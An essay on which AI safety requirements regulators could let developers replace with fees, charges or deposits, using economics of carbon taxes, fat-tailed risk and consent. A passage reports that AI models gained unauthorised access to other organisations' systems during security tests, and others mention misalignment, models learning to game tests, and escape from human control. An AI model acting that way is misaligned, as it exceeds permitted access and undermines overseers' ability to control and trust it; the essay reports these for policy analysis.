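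Legislators can also require officials to act, rather than leaving the decision to them. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order miners out, and does not have to weigh the cost to the company or ask a minister for permission. An AI law could similarly require officials to block any release if the developer has not submitted an assessment. This works well for facts that an official can check in a few minutes, such as whether a document exists. If the law instead required suspension whenever a model was "unreasonably dangerous", officials who feared a shutdown could avoid it by deciding that the danger was reasonable.

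## Which AI safety requirements could be open to payment

If a developer files a form a day late, regulators should charge it a small fee rather than shut down its model, but they should not sell permission to release a model that could help someone make a deadly virus. Most requirements fall between these cases. Payment can replace compliance without defeating a rule's purpose if six conditions hold, and the schemes that failed in other fields usually lacked at least one of them.

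### Six conditions

The payment is supposed to match the harm, so officials have to be able to measure the harm and agree on what to count. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on which event they consider. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving harmful advice in any conversation. It looks safe in a single conversation, but over 10 million conversations a year it will harm about ten people. If each harm costs $50,000, the right charge is 5 cents a conversation, or $500,000 a year.

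The harm should also build up gradually. A slightly low charge per tonne of carbon dioxide results in slightly too much carbon dioxide, but if the harm jumps at some threshold, a slightly low charge can lead to a disaster. That is why Weitzman preferred fixed quantities in such cases.

A safety requirement could be open to payment only if someone can reverse the harm from not complying or compensate the people who suffer it. Money can replace a stolen deposit or pay to refill a reservoir, but it cannot bring back the dead or retrieve a model once thieves have copied it.

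A requirement should be open to payment only if the firm could pay for all the harm that might result. A firm that couldn't, known as "judgment-proof", has no financial reason to avoid the part of the harm it could never pay for.

A safety requirement should be open to payment only if it doesn't matter which firm causes the harm. Suppose any developer could pay $10 million to skip a biological safety test. The maker of a weather model would have little reason to pay, because its model would pass. The developer most willing to pay would be the one that expects the test to find a danger.

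Finally, officials must still get the information they need when a firm pays instead of complying. A factory that pays a carbon tax still reports its emissions, so officials can raise the tax if emissions grow. If a developer pays instead of reporting an accident, officials cannot tell whether they charged too little. This may be the most important of the six conditions, because without that information officials cannot tell when any of the others has failed.

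### Nine requirements

| Requirement | Measurable | Adds up in small amounts | Reversible or compensable | Affordable | Same whoever causes it | Information survives | Could payment replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and water use | Yes | Yes, except in a shortage | Mostly | Yes | Yes, within one grid or river basin | Yes, if metering stays compulsory | Yes |
| Precautions against small financial losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Mostly | Yes, through damages |
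| Late paperwork | Yes | Yes | Yes, once filed | Yes | Mostly | Yes, once filed | For the delay only |
| Labelling of AI content | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Usually | No | No | Only for brief faults |
| Incident reporting | No | No | No | Depends on the incident | No | No | No |
| Pre-release assessment | No | No | No | Not for severe harm | No | No | No |
| Security of model weights | No | No | No | Not for severe harm | No | Partly | No |
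| Safeguards against biological misuse | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Limits on models that could escape human control | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Energy and water come closest to meeting every condition. Bornstein and Bedi cite a forecast that data centres' water consumption will more than double by 2030, to 1,200 billion litres. They discuss a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity, which would cost a 100-megawatt site running at full power about $46 million a year. They object that the tax would penalise sites that use clean energy, but officials could avoid this by taxing emissions instead of electricity. Water use needs a fixed limit as well as a price, because in a drought a town's supply may depend on the last million litres.

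A developer that files its ownership statement ten days late, at $1,000 a day, pays $10,000 for the extra time, and the state still gets the statement. But the charge has to keep growing until the developer files. If it were capped at $100,000, the developer could pay that sum and never file, which would turn the late charge into an exemption fee.

Letting companies pay to leave labels off AI-generated pictures would make the remaining labels less useful. Suppose half the pictures people see online are AI-generated. If all of those carry labels, people can trust any picture without one. If the makers of a fifth of the AI pictures pay to leave the labels off, one unlabelled picture in six is AI-generated, and people have reason to doubt the real ones too. The harm also depends on who pays, and a company whose customers fake news photographs has more reason to pay to hide their origin than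 one whose tool makes cartoon avatars. California's AI Transparency Act sets a penalty of $5,000 a day per violation for large providers of AI tools that make images, video or audio. A single continuing violation would therefore cost about $1.8 million a year, which a large company could easily treat as a fee. A charge makes more sense when labelling software breaks down for a few hours.

### Incident reports and assessments

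Incident reports are also paperwork and may take only an afternoon to write, but officials rely on them to decide which tests to require, which models to inspect and how large a fine should be. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. If companies could pay instead of reporting, they could withhold the evidence that SB 53 is meant to produce.

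Suppose developers have 100 incidents in a year, 90 minor and 10 serious, and may pay $2 million per incident to keep it secret. Reporting a minor incident costs $100,000 in staff time and bad publicity, while reporting a serious one costs $50 million in lost customers. The developers will report the 90 minor incidents and pay to hide the other 10. The state will collect $20 million, and its records will show no serious incidents.

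Companies also have to look for incidents before they can report them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, its staff found some the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

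A company that could pay a flat fee instead of disclosing incidents would have little reason to search for them so widely. All four incidents also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. If that partner had other customers, they needed the warning as much as any regulator did, and a payment to the state would not have warned them.

A developer has a better argument for skipping an assessment when its new model is only a slightly faster version of one it has already tested, because repeating every test might reveal nothing. Officials should then grant an exemption based on the evidence, free of charge. A payment does not strengthen weak evidence, just as a share of the revenue did not make chip exports to China any safer.

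Requirements to secure model weights allow a similar exception. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, the theft of an old one harms almost nobody but its developer, so there is little reason for the law to require expensive protection. If the model is more capable than those available for download, the harm depends on who steals it, which the developer can't control.

### How well anyone can measure severe risk

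Setting a charge for a severe risk requires a numerical probability, but developers mostly describe risks in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates undetected severe and pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "very unlikely", and several other risks as "low". An official who took a "low" risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe to mean 1% would set the charge at $10 billion, while one who took it to mean 0.01% would set it at $100 million.

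Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR checked the misalignment part of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the company was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

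If models are safe mainly because they are not yet very capable, a charge based on today's risk will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also find that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure. One reason is that the best models score near the top of existing tests, so their scores cannot show which of them is stronger.

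METR has also examined the risk that AI will automate AI research, and concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low (METR, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider would struggle to check either judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Even the researchers at both organisations who had that evidence were unsure how to interpret it.

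A developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. If the company had owed a fee for each month without a working safeguard, it would have paid nothing while it believed the safeguard was working.

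Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that "there are no settled methods" for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Training may just teach models to do well on the tests, and she finds most companies' claims too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds no consensus on the best way to model AI risk, even though the EU's code of practice asks developers to use state-of-the-art methods.

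Expert estimates don't settle how large the charge should be. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic results by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. They also gave substantial probability to much milder results, starting at $1 million in damage. A charge based on $1 million in damage would be at least 100,000 times too small to cover $100 billion or more.

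Some researchers are more hopeful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for turning test results and expert judgment into numbers, and tries them on AI-assisted cyberattacks. Analysts can check numerical predictions against what happens. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures barely change, they know they have to revise it. Such checks may well make it possible to charge firms for common cyberattacks, but they don't help with a disaster that happens once or never.

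*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing a method from terrorism insurance, because no list exists of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has happened. One team could write equally detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and underwriters could estimate the probability and cost of each. The paper concedes that the deepest uncertainty would remain, because underwriters can't assess a disaster nobody has imagined.

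### Fat tails

Even if officials could list every disaster, the largest ones might make it impossible to settle on a charge. Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a 1-in-100 chance in a given year, which adds $100 million to that year's expected loss. If the chance falls tenfold with every extra $10 billion of damage, a $100 billion disaster has a chance of 1 in 100 billion and adds one dollar. With this kind of distribution, which statisticians call thin-tailed, officials can safely ignore anything larger.

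Now suppose the chance of a disaster falls tenfold only when the damage grows tenfold. A $100 billion disaster then has a 1-in-1,000 chance, a $1 trillion disaster has a 1-in-10,000 chance, and each adds another $100 million to the expected loss. This distribution has a fat tail, meaning the chance of an extreme loss shrinks more slowly than exponentially. In this example, the expected loss keeps growing as officials add larger disasters to the calculation.

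Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance makes tails fatter, meaning that it raises the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. If a quantity follows a bell curve whose average and width are both known, the chance of a result five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If statisticians know the average but have to estimate the width from ten observations, a standard method gives about one in 3,700, because the real curve may be wider than the sample suggests. More observations would narrow the gap, but disasters are too rare to provide them.

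Weitzman's main example is how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Averaging 22 studies, he found roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for methane and carbon dioxide escaping from thawing soils, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", but thought nobody had a clearly better method.

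Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that if the distribution of possible losses has a fat tail and people dislike risk strongly enough, the expected loss of welfare becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no answer. Analysts can get a finite estimate only by deciding how much the survival of civilisation is worth, and the result depends heavily on that figure.

The economist William Nordhaus stresses that the theorem holds only under special conditions, a fat tail combined with strong risk aversion. Taken literally, it also implies that a society should give up almost everything to avoid a minute chance of extinction. The same reasoning applies to asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, and no society could give up almost everything for each of them. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a country facing several possible catastrophes may do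 best not to prevent some of them, even if each would be worth preventing on its own. Weitzman later described the infinite result as an extreme that nobody should believe.

The critics are probably right that the expected loss is not infinite, but a fee can fail even when the loss is finite. Suppose the chance of a disaster falls fivefold, instead of tenfold, each time the damage becomes ten times as large. Counting disasters of up to $10 trillion, the expected loss rises from $400 million to $1.5 billion a year, and the largest disaster accounts for more than half of it. Officials could not determine from any record of past AI accidents which rate is right. The critics' point about competing catastrophes also applies to bans, since a fat tail alone does not justify forbidding everything that might go wrong.

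### Buying the right to pollute

Some critics object to payment even when officials can set the right price. In December 1997, days after governments agreed on the Kyoto climate treaty, the Harvard political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in the *New York Times* against letting countries trade rights to emit. He thought trading would remove the stigma from pollution, much as charging people to litter would. He also worried that if rich countries could buy their way out of cutting their own emissions, others would lose the sense that everyone was sharing the sacrifice.

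Sandel (2013) argued to economists that a market may allocate goods efficiently and still lead people to take the wrong attitude toward them. He gave the example of kidneys. People can already buy them on the black market, so the question is whether the law should allow the sale.

Many economists wrote to the newspaper to disagree. Blinder (1987) had already made the main reply in *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts*, where he argued that fees or marketable licences can reach a given level of pollution more cheaply than orders to each factory, so a country that refuses to use them gets dirtier air for the same money. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997) answered Sandel directly, defending trade in emission rights as a responsible way to confront global warming. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejects three further objections: that pollution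 is immoral in itself, that money cannot properly value the environment, and that selling "environmental indulgences" unfairly favours the rich.

The economists are right that the older rules let a factory pollute for free up to its emission limit, whereas a tax charges for that pollution. Sandel later partly changed his mind. He accepted that emitting carbon dioxide, which everyone does by breathing, is not wrong in itself, unlike dropping litter in a canyon. He still objected to rich countries paying others to change while keeping their own wasteful habits.

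For AI, the distinction Sandel came to accept is more useful than his original objection. Running a data centre on a shared grid is like emitting carbon dioxide: it is acceptable in moderation, and a price can discourage it. Releasing a powerful model without checking whether it is dangerous is more like driving drunk. Hardly anyone would want to sell permits for drunk driving, which wrongs other people on the road even when the driver gets home safely.

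### People who never agreed to the risk

People whom a dangerous AI system might kill have usually had no chance to ask for payment or refuse the risk, whereas miners can ask for higher wages to do dangerous work, or leave. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported one estimate of the risk in September 2026, after a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar concerns. Many experts would give a much lower figure, but the people who bear the risk include billions who own no shares in any AI company and had no say in its plans.

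Paying them all would be impossible even for risks far smaller than that. If a release added 0.2 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths would be 16 million, given a world population of about 8.2 billion. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so the bill would be more than $200 trillion, well above the world's yearly output. At $1 million a life, it would still be $16 trillion. Even at a risk of about one in a million, the bill at $13 million a life would be about $107 billion, which only the very richest companies could pay.

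Any realistic fee would also go to a government, and most of the people at risk live under other governments. If a company paid $1 billion and the government divided it equally among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about 12 cents. Tying the fee to turnover would be fairer to small companies that compete with rich ones, but it would not help the people at risk, who would still not have agreed to the risk.

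The usual reply is that people routinely impose risks on one another without individual consent, as when drivers endanger pedestrians or aircraft fly over houses. Requiring consent would rule out much of ordinary life. These risks are acceptable largely because they are small, most people share the benefits, and elected legislatures have set limits on them. A legislature could accept some AI risk on its citizens' behalf in the same way, though it has a much weaker claim to do so for foreigners. It is harder to see why paying a fee should give a company that authority, especially if other companies could not afford the fee.

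### What it costs to refuse every trade-off

Many people find it offensive even to compare lives with money. In a 2000 study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital manager choosing between saving a sick boy and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants judged a manager who chose the boy after long deliberation more harshly than one who chose him quickly.

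But refusing to compare can lead to more deaths. In 1996 the policy researchers Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 ways of preventing deaths in the United States, from medical screening to pollution controls. They estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would save about 60,000 more people a year.

Delaying a model for safety checks can also lead to deaths. Suppose a medical model would save 10,000 lives a year, so about 380 people would die because of a two-week assessment. If the assessment lowers the chance of an accident that would kill a million people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 1,000 lives on average and is worth the delay. If the accident would kill 100,000 people, the same reduction saves only 100 lives on average, and the delay does more harm than good.

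This is a strong argument against rules that ignore their own drawbacks, but a much weaker one for letting firms pay instead of complying. An official could make the same calculation and shorten the medical model's assessment, whoever developed it. If the developer could pay to skip the assessment, the decision would depend on how much the company expected to earn in those two weeks, and the developer of a video game character that earned twice as much would have a stronger claim to an exemption.

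### The case for allowing payment more widely

Firms tend to do only what a rule requires. A developer that has passed its assessment gains nothing under the rule by making its model safer still, while a charge for each harm keeps rewarding improvement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) makes this argument about AI agents that trade with one another. Careful checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win the business. The paper proposes charges that would make an agent's price reflect its cost to society. An agent adding information to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the information was already there, but little if it added new, verifiable facts.

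*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) adds that markets already govern AI through insurance, audits, purchasing rules and investor checks. Some AI providers have promised to cover their customers' legal losses without limit to keep selling to them. This gives those providers a direct reason to prevent the losses without an official having to write a rule.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to other businesses. These customers will pay more for a safer model because accidents cost them money, and competition among them generally increases spending on safety. Audits and fines increase this spending further at no cost to the public budget, though they reduce profits and may slow adoption. But the paper's economic model leaves out catastrophic risks, and business customers have little reason to pay extra to protect the public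 from a pandemic.

Deposits are perhaps the most promising form of payment. Michigan charged a deposit on bottles and got 95% of them back within a year. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that an AI company could likewise pay a deposit and recover it with interest after a set period if its model has caused no safety problems. Suppose the deposit is $1 billion and a precaution would cut the chance of losing it from 5% to 2%. The precaution would then save the developer $30 million on average. Because the state holds the money before anything goes wrong, the deposit also largely solves the problem of firms that cannot pay for harms of up to $1 billion. But a company with $1 billion at stake has a strong reason to hide its accidents, so deposits would need strict reporting duties that firms could not pay to avoid.

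Supporters of payment can also argue that officials are often afraid to enforce a ban, and that an unenforced ban may protect people less than a charge officials collect every month. This argument is most convincing for frequent, moderate harms, such as agents overloading websites or making billing errors, because officials would soon see if the charge was too low.

### The case for allowing none

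Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of red lines for AI partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban these weapons outright instead of managing the risk. Under the chemical weapons treaty, no government can buy the right to stockpile nerve gas, even if it would store the gas carefully and could pay for the damage from any leak.

The best argument against allowing payment in place of minor duties is that it would save firms very little. Filing an incident report or publishing a safety framework costs a frontier developer almost nothing. When compliance is expensive, it is usually because the company has found a danger or has not finished looking for one. Large savings would therefore come mostly from letting firms pay to avoid the duties that matter most.

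Companies would also argue over where to draw the line. Suppose a law lets developers pay for "administrative" breaches but not "substantive" ones. A developer that releases a model with one chapter of its assessment missing will call it late paperwork. If the missing chapter covers biological risks, an official can't tell whether the breach is minor until someone has assessed those risks. If officials wrongly treat a few such breaches as administrative, other developers will learn that they can pay to skip the work, as parents in Haifa apparently learned from a 10-shekel fine that they could pay to pick up their children late from daycare.

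A total ban on payment would still go too far. Capping a data centre's electricity use, however much it is willing to pay, would waste money without protecting anyone from a dangerous model. A company also should not need an official's permission for every activity that might cause a billing error it could easily refund. A legislature could meet most of the objections by making it the general rule that payment does not release a company from a duty, and listing the exceptions in the statute. A developer that wanted a new exception would then have to persuade legislators in public, before it knew which of its models would need one.
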